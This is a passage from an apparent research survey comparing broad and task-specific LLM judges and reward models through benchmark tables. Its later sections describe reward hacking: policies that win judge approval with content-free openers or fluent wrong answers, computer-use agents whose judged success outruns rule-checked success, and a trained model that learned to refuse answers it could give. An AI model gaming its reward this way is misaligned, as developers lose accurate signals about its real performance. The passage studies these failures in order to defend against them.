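| ProcessBench | Finding the first faulty step | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| JudgeBench | Telling correct answers from incorrect ones | 59.4 | 64.3 |
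| PPE Correctness | Telling correct answers from incorrect ones | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | Judging content despite misleading style | 89.9 | 90.5 |

The largest gain, on When2Call, is weak evidence of transfer because the training data included preference pairs from that benchmark's creators. RM-Bench is more relevant to exploitation, and FARE-20B gained only 0.6 points on it. The 8-billion-parameter judge had more room to improve but gained only 1.1 points, reaching 79.2. Neither starting model had trained on one narrow preference dataset, so they may have relied on few narrow shortcuts that broader training could remove. Still, training on 2.5 million examples did little to reduce the influence of style.

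Vu and colleagues tested FLAMe for bias more directly, using CoBBLEr, a benchmark that measures six ways irrelevant information can sway a judge. FLAMe had an average bias of 0.13, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4, and was less sensitive to the length and order of the answers. It did worse on one measure, because a claim that most people preferred one of the answers swayed FLAMe (0.18) but not GPT-4 (0.00). The researchers reported no scores for the original PaLM model, so it is unclear which of these differences came from training on many tasks.

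Even a judge trained on varied outputs may not have seen the kinds that a policy learns to exploit. FARE's training data includes attempts by 12 language models from six families, which should help it judge outputs from other models. But the policies in Huang and colleagues' experiments earned reward with single symbols and strings of gibberish, which are rare among genuine attempts at any task. A judge trained on many tasks can also be narrow in other ways. FLAMe trained mainly on English text and could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Vu and colleagues warned that it might do poorly on other languages and long documents.

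### One task or six

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares single-task and pooled training more directly. Its judges evaluate images, and all started from the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct. The researchers used six datasets covering visual quality, the match between an image and its description, and safety. They trained a separate judge on each dataset and one judge on all six. One set of these judges was trained with supervised fine-tuning on the labels, and a second set was trained with GRPO and wrote out its reasoning before the verdict.

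The table shows macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised, one task | Supervised, six tasks | GRPO, one task | GRPO, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 68.0 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Technical quality | 63.2 | 77.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Rationality | 64.8 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| Match with text (SeeTRUE) | 80.0 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
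| Match with text (ImageReward) | 55.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| Safety | 72.8 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 85.2 |

With supervised training, pooling raised the score by an average of 1.7 points. The largest gains came on naturalness, technical quality and rationality, three related tasks from the same benchmark. With GRPO, pooling barely changed the score, lowering it by 0.2 points on average. The pooled judges also trained on about 33,600 examples, compared with 4,800 to 7,300 for each single-task judge, so the supervised gains may come from the additional data rather than the variety of tasks.

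Wu and colleagues then tested their judges on MJ-Bench. The judges had learned to evaluate one image at a time, but here they had to choose the better of two. The test again covered safety and how well an image matches a description. On safety, the untrained model scored 73.1%, the supervised judge trained on all six tasks scored 49.4%, and the GRPO judge trained on the same tasks scored 82.2%. On matching images to descriptions, the scores were 59.4%, 55.8% and 60.6%, in the same order.

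This is strong evidence that mixing tasks is not enough to make a judge general. All six training tasks had the same single-image format, so a judge could rely on that format as a shortcut in every task, and pooling the tasks would not be expected to remove that shortcut. GRPO avoided the problem, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of written reasoning. Wu and colleagues didn't run the single-task judges on MJ-Bench, so it is unknown whether training on six tasks transferred better than training on one.

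The earlier VersaPRM experiment, which held the amount of data fixed, supports training on a broad range of subjects. But both of its scorers did the same task, rating the steps of a solution, and neither served as a reward.

### Whether written criteria help

Liu and colleagues tested the premise about criteria before building DeepSeek-GRM. They asked models to judge pairs of answers with no principles, with principles the model had written itself, and with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The filtered set included only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict.

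| Judge and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, following instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four cases. Filtered principles helped in all four, but the filter used the correct verdicts for the test examples, which a judge wouldn't have in practice. The filtered results therefore show how much good principles could help, but not whether a judge can find them. Training partly taught DeepSeek-GRM to do so, since removing the principles from the trained model lowered its average score on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

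Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry scorer from the same Gemma model, on all the training data that suited its format. It outputs a score without writing principles or a critique.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry scorer | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

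Each scorer scored higher on two benchmarks. The Bradley–Terry scorer was better where answers were objectively right or wrong, and DeepSeek-GRM was much better on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. With 32 evaluations per example, DeepSeek-GRM's average rose to 71.0, and to 72.8 when a second model filtered out the weaker evaluations. Broad training data didn't make the Bradley–Terry scorer equally good everywhere. DeepSeek-GRM's training data was also broad, so the scorers' different strengths must come from how they were trained and how they produced scores.

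### What a judge keeps from its original model

Training a model to judge can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used MMLU-Pro to measure knowledge and IFEval to measure how well models follow precise instructions. They compared CompassJudger-2 with the ordinary Qwen2.5 models and with RISE, which was trained mainly to choose between two answers.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
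| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.4 | 73.2 |
| RISE, 7 billion | 51.6 | 44.2 |
| CompassJudger-2, 7 billion | 52.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| RISE, 32 billion | 67.9 | 62.9 |
| CompassJudger-2, 32 billion | 69.2 | 79.5 |

RISE had most of the ordinary models' knowledge but was much worse at following instructions. A judge that follows instructions poorly can't make good use of written criteria or corrections. CompassJudger-2 avoided this loss, and its training data included general instruction examples to prevent it. The two projects differed in other ways too, so the table doesn't prove that a narrow range of judging tasks caused RISE's losses.

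It is less clear whether these general examples improve judging itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed them from CompassJudger-2's training data, its general abilities suffered but its judging barely changed. When Liu and colleagues removed them from an early version of DeepSeek-GRM, its average score on judging benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 63.3. The results probably differ because CompassJudger-2 started from a model that could already follow instructions, while DeepSeek-GRM started from a pretrained model that had to learn to follow them from the general examples.

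A broad judge can also become narrower during its own reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that with a weak KL penalty, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, including ordinary chat and harmlessness. Training was most stable with a penalty weight of 0.08, twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Whether a judge keeps the original model's abilities therefore depends on how developers train it as well as on the range of its data.

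### Correcting a flaw in the instructions

A developer who finds that a discriminative reward model favours long answers usually has to collect new comparisons and retrain it. With a judge that reads instructions, the developer can instead add a sentence telling it to ignore length. This is a practical advantage only if the judge follows the instruction.

The FARE judges have instructions to ignore the order, length and formatting of answers, but they still gave inconsistent verdicts on about one pair in six when Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. Consistency had improved during training, from 73% to 82% for the smaller judge and from 78% to 83% for the larger one. Each training batch had the same mixture of tasks, so the steady improvement within a run reflects more training rather than a wider range of tasks.

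In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an off-the-shelf judge accepted one kind of content-free answer 37% of the time, even though its prompt included an instruction to reject nonsense. Such an instruction can reduce errors but still leave too many for the judge to be safe to use in reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues added a statement to the judges' instructions saying that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct and complete. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, RISE's accuracy fell by 10.67%, while CompassJudger-2 was less affected. The added preference applied only when both answers were good, so it should rarely have changed the verdict, and RISE seems to have applied it too widely.

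That result shows that CompassJudger-2 is stable, but not that developers can correct it, because a judge that ignored the new sentence would also have kept its score. A better test would give the judge an instruction that should reverse some verdicts and leave others unchanged, then check both groups.

### Trained judges and off-the-shelf models

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several off-the-shelf language models with eight models trained for evaluation, including CompassJudger-2 and DeepSeek-GRM. The paper calls the second group "specialised", meaning that they were trained as judges, not that they were limited to a narrow range of tasks.

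| Model | Trained as a judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 57.7% | 78.8% | 65.7% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Yes | 55.8% | 76.3% | 66.5% |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | Yes | 63.4% | 89.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Yes | 56.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Yes | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | No | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

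DeepSeek-R1-70B, an off-the-shelf reasoning model, had a better average rank than any of the eight trained judges. Its lead was largest on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge. Evidently a model can resist that kind of error without being trained as a judge. Nor does such training guarantee resistance, since DeepSeek-GRM, a trained judge with 27 billion parameters, did only slightly better overall than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

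Comparing CompassJudger-2-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives better support for broad training, because the first was trained from the second. CompassJudger-2-7B beat both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B on all three benchmarks. JudgeLRM-7B, by contrast, was no better overall than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues group it with recent judges trained by reinforcement learning, typically on a small amount of data for one task. The difference between the two judges' results is consistent with the case for broad training, but the judges also differ in their training methods and amounts of data.

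Benchmark scores vary considerably between research teams. On JudgeBench, Zhang and colleagues reported 63.1% for CompassJudger-2-7B and 23.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a gap of about 40 points. Qian and colleagues found a gap of less than 6 points, almost entirely because Qwen scored much higher in their test. A score of 23.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues counted inconsistent or unreadable verdicts as errors. Much of CompassJudger's apparent advantage in judgement may therefore come from giving more consistent or correctly formatted verdicts.

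Qian and colleagues' own judge did better than all the others. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 8,500 examples from a single source, Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations between users and language models. In each example, several models evaluate two answers, discuss any disagreement and reach a verdict. The judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, 91.3% on RewardBench and 87.5% on RM-Bench.

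The conversations cover many subjects, but choosing between two answers is only one evaluation task. Good results on these benchmarks therefore do not require training on a wide range of evaluation tasks. The researchers reported no scores for the untrained Qwen3-14B, so some of the advantage may come from a newer starting model. Even a strong general judge improved with specialisation, gaining 1.1 to 3.5 points from further training on 200 to 500 examples from each benchmark's domain.

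### Training a policy with a broad judge

Most of these results measure static accuracy. Vu and colleagues used FLAMe to rerank code, Zhang and colleagues used CompassJudger-2's critiques to help models revise their answers, and Liu and colleagues left reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-GRM for future work. FARE is the exception, because its developers used it as a verifier with reference answers and compared the trained policies on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

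Xu and colleagues reported that training with FARE-20B raised the policy's average score from 34.3 to 45.2. The other averages here are inferred from the relative gains they reported for the other verifiers.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 34.3 |
| String matching | 39.6 |
| General-Verifier | 41.3 |
| FARE-8B | 43.1 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 |

FARE-20B's advantage over string matching mostly shows the value of recognising correct answers in different forms. The comparison with General-Verifier is more informative because both are learned scorers. But General-Verifier also covers many subjects, so it is narrow only in the evaluation task it performs, and it is much smaller than FARE-20B.

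The experiment also did not include gpt-oss-20B as a verifier without FARE's training. On a difficult test of matching answers to references, gpt-oss-20B scored 83.6% and FARE-20B scored 85.1%. This small difference suggests much of the better policy's advantage could come from gpt-oss-20B itself. The smaller judge gained more from training, improving from 72.6% to 78.4% on the same test.

The reward also included a length penalty that didn't depend on the judge. Even when the verifier accepted an answer, the policy lost up to half a point if the answer's length differed from the reference's. This would have lowered the reward for long strings of gibberish, whichever verifier was used. Xu and colleagues didn't report how often FARE accepted wrong answers as training went on, so the higher benchmark scores don't show how hard FARE was to exploit.

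None of these studies isolates the effect of breadth on exploitation. An experiment that did would train two judges from the same starting model, with the same output form and amount of data, one on a single evaluation task and the other on many. It would then train a policy against each judge for long enough to find that judge's weaknesses. If the pooled example is a fair guide, the policy trained against the narrow judge would learn to write longer answers, and both policies would learn to sound more confident.

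## Where a task-specific scorer is the more accurate one

General preference data mostly records which of two answers people like better. Some tasks depend on a distinction that this data rarely covers, such as whether an answer follows from a particular document. A small scorer trained on a few thousand examples of that distinction can learn to recognize differences that much larger general scorers miss.

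### Answers that depend on documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer it. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model should refuse. In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues built reward models for this task from just 4,000 preference pairs. Language models from several families answered search queries, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for relevance and for support in the documents. The documents couldn't answer one query in ten, and for those the preferred response was a refusal. The team also balanced how often each model's answers were preferred and rejected, so that a scorer would gain little by recognising which model wrote an answer.

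On ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 answer pairs, a task-specific model with 24 billion parameters picked the better answer 75.2% of the time. The best general reward model, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 80,000 pairs, did so 59.7% of the time.

| What the pairs test | General, 27 billion | RAGferee, 24 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when the documents allow it | 88.8% | 92.4% |
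| Refusing when they don't | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% |

Correct refusals and concise answers to questions account for almost three quarters of the accuracy gap between the specialist and the general model. When a refusal was right, the general model ranked an unsupported answer above it 77% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. The specialist had no clear advantage on completeness.

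The specialists also scored well above judges with 70 billion parameters, but that comparison is less fair because the judges' test was stricter. A judge had to pick the better answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%, against 50% for a reward model that rates each answer separately. SFR-Judge, a 70-billion-parameter judge trained on 680,000 pairs, scored 51.4%. Coman and colleagues also trained judges that name the better answer, and the best of these, with 14 billion parameters, scored 53.9% on the same test, behind OpenAI's o1 at 55.3%. That 14-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% before training on the 4,000 pairs.

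The content of the pairs mattered more than their number. With 1,000 pairs, the reward models already scored higher than every earlier model. When Coman and colleagues left out the documents and the labels for factual support, the 24-billion-parameter model fell to 56.9%, about the same as the general reward models.

A second benchmark for the same task, RAG-RewardBench, reversed the result: the general 27-billion-parameter model scored 74.1% and the best specialist 63.1%. Removing the documents from the test lowered the general model's score by only about four points and raised the specialist's to 69.2%. Coman and colleagues conclude that this benchmark mostly measures general preferences, which is plausible. The reversal also means that a specialist's lead can disappear on data that covers the same subject but is constructed differently. Coman and colleagues left using their models in policy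 training for future work. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) extends the idea to law, with 1,220 pairs that include criminal law questions, and again measures accuracy on pairs of answers.

### Ranking search results

In *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization*, Chen and Wu (2026) compared a retrieval specialist with general judges on 15 search tasks. Each scorer reordered the same ten documents per query. They measured the rankings with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

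| Scorer | Change in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B (specialist) | +3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +2.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | −3.32 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | −4.87 |

A specialist reranker with 4 billion parameters slightly outperformed a leading commercial model, and two general models made the results worse. This may be partly because the reranker outputs a probability, which can separate almost any two documents, while the general judges graded relevance from 0 to 5, which makes ties likely.

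In a separate experiment, Chen and Wu used the reranker's scores to optimise query embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system compares with its documents. They learned one small vector per task and added it to every query's embedding. With ten scores per query, this improved nDCG@10 by 6.36 points, while using the same scores to reorder the documents improved it by 3.21. The gain was real, because the relevance labels used to calculate nDCG@10 were not used in the optimisation. But Chen and Wu did not train a policy. The vector could only change which existing documents ranked highest, so the reranker never scored text written to raise its scores.

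### Reranking, search and revision

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a scorer improves another model's answers in mathematics, code and instruction following. For selection tasks it reports

helpfulness = (result with the scorer − default result) / (best possible result − default result)

The default is the single answer the model gives without sampling. If the default is right 60% of the time, perfect selection would reach 80%, and a judge's selection reaches 64%, then the judge's helpfulness is 0.2, because it gains 4 of the 20 possible percentage points.

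When reranking ten answers, the best 70-billion-parameter judge scored 0.177 and the best reward model scored 0.113. None of the three reward models had more than 27 billion parameters, and the best 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.039. These reward models, too, were trained on general preferences, so the result is weak evidence about narrow scorers.

The beam search task included a task-specific scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which rates individual steps in mathematics. In beam search, the policy writes ten candidate next lines, the scorer keeps five, and the policy writes two continuations of each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 0.195, while the best 70-billion-parameter judge reached 0.138. The mathematics scorer even helped with code, which suggests that its advantage came less from knowing mathematics than from training to rate partial answers, whereas the judges had trained on complete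 ones.

General judges can also write criticism for a model to act on, which a reward model can't. This brought no benefit in the revision task, where the judges' results ranged from 0.94 to just under 1 times the better of reranking and the default answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the criticism often focused on style and missed actual mistakes. The judges they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

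### Judging computer-use agents

To score a computer-use agent, which operates software by clicking and typing, a judge must decide from screenshots and a record of actions whether the agent completed its task. In *CODA*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B before and after training on 4,700 labelled judgements of agents' runs. On web tasks, the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. On scientific software, which was further from the training data, it rose only from 41.5% to 43.7%. Accepting a run only after four unanimous verdicts raised the share for scientific software to 58.6%, so repeated judging helped more than specialisation there.

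*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 general judges on 1,019 runs with human verdicts, then trained a specialist, OS-Shepherd-9B, from Qwen3.5-9B. The hard set in the table contains 284 of the runs, 70% of them failures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Accuracy, hard set | Failed runs accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
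| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 14.0% | 60.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 40.1% | 39.4% | 85.9% |

Specialisation greatly improved the small model but didn't make it as good as the best general judges. Sun and colleagues took its training labels from runs on which several strong general judges agreed, so any mistake those judges share can enter the data as a correct label.

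Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while using a different selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%. Relying on that text is a worrying weakness in a reward, since the policy writes it and can learn to claim success more convincingly. OS-Shepherd-9B accepts far fewer failed runs than the model it started from, which should help, but Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with it as the reward.

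### A check against rule-based outcomes

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did train policies. SeekJudge-9B is a specialist judge that condenses a run into text notes, examines single screenshots to answer specific questions, and then scores the run. Its training data came from larger general models and covers 10,905 tasks in nearly 1,500 applications. Wan and colleagues compared it as a reward with CUAJudge and OS-Themis, two judging systems that use general models, and with the tasks' built-in rule-based checks.

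Every training run received a verdict from both the judge and the rules. When a judge supplied the reward, the rules' verdict didn't count towards it. The table shows how the two pass rates changed over 75 steps for policies based on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three kinds of software. All figures are percentage points, and the gap is the judge's pass rate minus the rules'.

| Reward | Rise by the judge | Rise by the rules | Gap at start | Gap at end |
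|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias. If the rule-based score is used as the measure of true quality, a widening gap between it and the judge's score is a sign that the bias is growing. The gap widened by 25.0 points for CUAJudge, 4.2 for SeekJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis.

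CUAJudge began stricter than the rules and ended much more lenient, although only the policy had changed. Static tests did not predict this. On all three benchmarks that Wan and colleagues used, runs accepted by CUAJudge, running on GPT-5-mini, had succeeded more often than runs accepted by SeekJudge-9B. OS-Themis was the least accurate of the three systems but had the smallest increase in the gap between its pass rate and the rules' pass rate. However, the policy also improved little when trained with it. The share of the rise in the judge's pass rate that the rules did not confirm was 37% for OS-Themis, 31% for SeekJudge and 83% for CUAJudge.

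Policies trained with SeekJudge also did best on separate test tasks, again measured by the rules. Across two base models, they succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 26.5% for policies trained on the rules themselves, 24.8% for CUAJudge and 24.1% for OS-Themis. The lead over rule-based training was 5.1 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B but only 1.5 points for the base model in the hacking check, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

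This is the best evidence here that a specialist can both judge accurately and resist exploitation, but it has several weaknesses. The rules make mistakes, so some of the unconfirmed gain may be genuine. A person who reviewed 71 disagreements between the rules and another judge, without knowing which verdict was which, sided with the judge in 48. SeekJudge also had help in matching the rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted the formula for its final score on about 1,000 runs that the same rules had labelled. Finally, they reported no policy whose reward came from an untrained model using SeekJudge's method, so the resistance could come from how SeekJudge examines evidence rather than from its specialised training.

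### What each judgement costs

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, so a small difference in price per judgement adds up. Sun and colleagues consider a modest run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, which requires 51,200 judgements. At the May 2026 prices they use, these judgements would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

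The specialist's training data also cost money, since it came from about 320,000 verdicts by other judges. If each had cost as much as an average GPT-5.5 verdict, the total would be about $14,000, which the specialist would recoup after six or seven such runs. For a single project, a general judge could be cheaper.

The judges in JETTS did better when comparing pairs of answers than when rating answers one at a time, but n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 would take 2,016 comparisons, while a reward model would need 64 scores.

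A judge's delay can matter as much as its price. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, keeps its language-model judge mainly for evaluation and offers a compact text classifier for training, because calling an outside judge for every attempt would slow training for little gain. SeekJudge reduces the delay by doing part of its work while the agent's software is still responding. In Wan and colleagues' tests, this cut the overhead, which was mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round.

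### When accuracy is enough

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed set is most informative when the outputs it will score resemble that set. Reranking and document search usually meet this condition, although selecting the highest-scored outputs favours those the scorer overrates. CODA's training came close to meeting it. Its judge first picked out successful runs, and the reward then measured how closely the policy's actions matched the actions in those runs. The policy could still learn bad actions from a wrongly accepted run, but the judge didn't score the policy's new attempts, so the policy couldn't find the judge's errors by trial and error.

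Accuracy can also keep a scorer from rewarding mistakes that a policy makes from the start. A model that answers questions from documents already writes both refusals and unsupported answers. The general reward model that preferred the unsupported answer in 77% of the relevant pairs would probably encourage such answers from the first update, without the policy having to find an unusual exploit. RAGferee is more accurate on those pairs, so it should be safer against unsupported answers, though its test pairs don't measure how it scores answers that ordinary models never write.

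Training can amplify even a small error on ordinary answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges slightly underrated certain kinds of correct answer. The trained model learned to refuse to give those answers even when it could produce them, and using a panel of judges with the same bias didn't prevent this. The error barely affects a judge's average accuracy if those answers are rare in the test.

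In live reinforcement learning, accuracy is a better guide when the run is short, the prompts stay within the scorer's task and the policy changes little. But a gap that is small after a few steps may not stay small. SeekJudge's gap grew by 4.2 points in 75 steps, and at a constant rate it would grow by about 17 points in 300 steps. The growth could be even larger, because exploitation often speeds up as successful exploits become more common.

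One remedy is to retrain the scorer as the policy changes, as DeepSeek tried. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) cites WebRL, a system for training web agents, as another example, but still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

Developers can also use rules or human reviewers to audit a sample of runs. Wan and colleagues audited every run this way. If developers audit 400 runs at the start and another 400 later, and the judge disagrees with the audit on about 30% of them, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 4 points. That is small enough to detect a shift as large as CUAJudge's, but a shift the size of SeekJudge's would be hard to distinguish from chance.

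## How policies exploit general judges

Policies learned to exploit CUAJudge, which relies on a general model, in only 75 training steps. In other experiments where a general judge supplied the reward, some policies wrote stock phrases instead of answering, some wrote fluent solutions with wrong results, and some refused questions they could have answered correctly. Most of the judges in these experiments were off-the-shelf language models with no further training as judges.

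### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a Qwen2.5-7B policy that collapsed while training on 30,000 questions. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was ten times larger and had a reference answer for every question. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged, despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with the same two-word opener, and the judge accepted about 90% of its answers.

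To find out how common the weakness was, the researchers tested 12 judges on ten content-free answers, which were blanks, punctuation marks and openers in several languages. They paired each answer with questions from five mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, and again gave the judges the reference answers. The table shows how often nine of the judges accepted the content-free answers. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one content-free answer on any one benchmark.

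| Judge | Trained as a verifier | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | No | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | Yes | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | Yes, with added negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

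All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 share the weakness. The general models' prompt already included an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, so instructions alone were a poor defence.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this vulnerability. On genuine attempts at the questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

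Results for the same model can also differ greatly between tests. Huang and colleagues found that the general Qwen2.5-72B model accepted only 1.2% of their probes, compared with 66.8% here. The two teams used different prompts, questions and content-free answers, so a low rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

Larger judges were sometimes easier to exploit. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters offered the best balance between rejecting empty answers and agreeing with GPT-4o on genuine ones. The models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers. The researchers suggest that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer.

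They tested this idea by removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, which fits the explanation. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges often need the question to decide whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing, so removing it is least useful as a remedy on open-ended questions, where developers most need a learned judge.

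### Repairing the judge with negative examples

Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so comparing the three models shows what each stage of training added. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 answers to questions in many subjects, with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had also rewarded the collapsed policy. Even so, Multi-sub RM accepted far fewer empty answers than either its starting model or the 72B model. The 72B model's labels were probably reliable because the training answers were genuine attempts.

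For Master-RM-7B, the researchers added 20,000 negative examples to the same data. To make each one, they had GPT-4o mini solve one of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of the solution, and labelled it wrong. That sentence usually restates the task without making progress. None of the ten test answers appeared in the added data, yet the worst-case acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human graders fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, and accuracy on a benchmark of difficult verification cases rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

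This is encouraging evidence for targeted training, since a modest number of examples of one weakness removed most of the weakness that remained after training on 160,000 ordinary answers. But the test used fixed answers that were much like the added examples. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) cites more direct evidence from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which a judge hardened against short deceptive strings no longer showed sudden rises in false positives when a policy trained against it.

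Blocking only known phrases is a weaker defense, because similar phrases can also fool the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to the openers it already had. It tested six of the matches on GPT-4o, which accepted one of them on half of the school mathematics questions.

### Fluent wrong answers

A fluent solution with one bad step is harder to label as wrong than an empty answer, which a judge can reject without checking any mathematics. This is especially true for a judge without a reference answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them itself, and trained on its own preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

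Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is right 20% of the time allows a gap of up to 80 percentage points. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. Severe exploitation is therefore most likely on tasks the policy usually gets wrong.

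Wang used separate policies and judges, and let the policies reason normally. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained them on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer. The reward was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

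Wang trained 12 of the possible policy–judge pairs, with two to four runs for each. To measure how deeply a policy exploited its judge, Wang first set an acceptance threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the untrained policy's correct answers. The depth of exploitation is then

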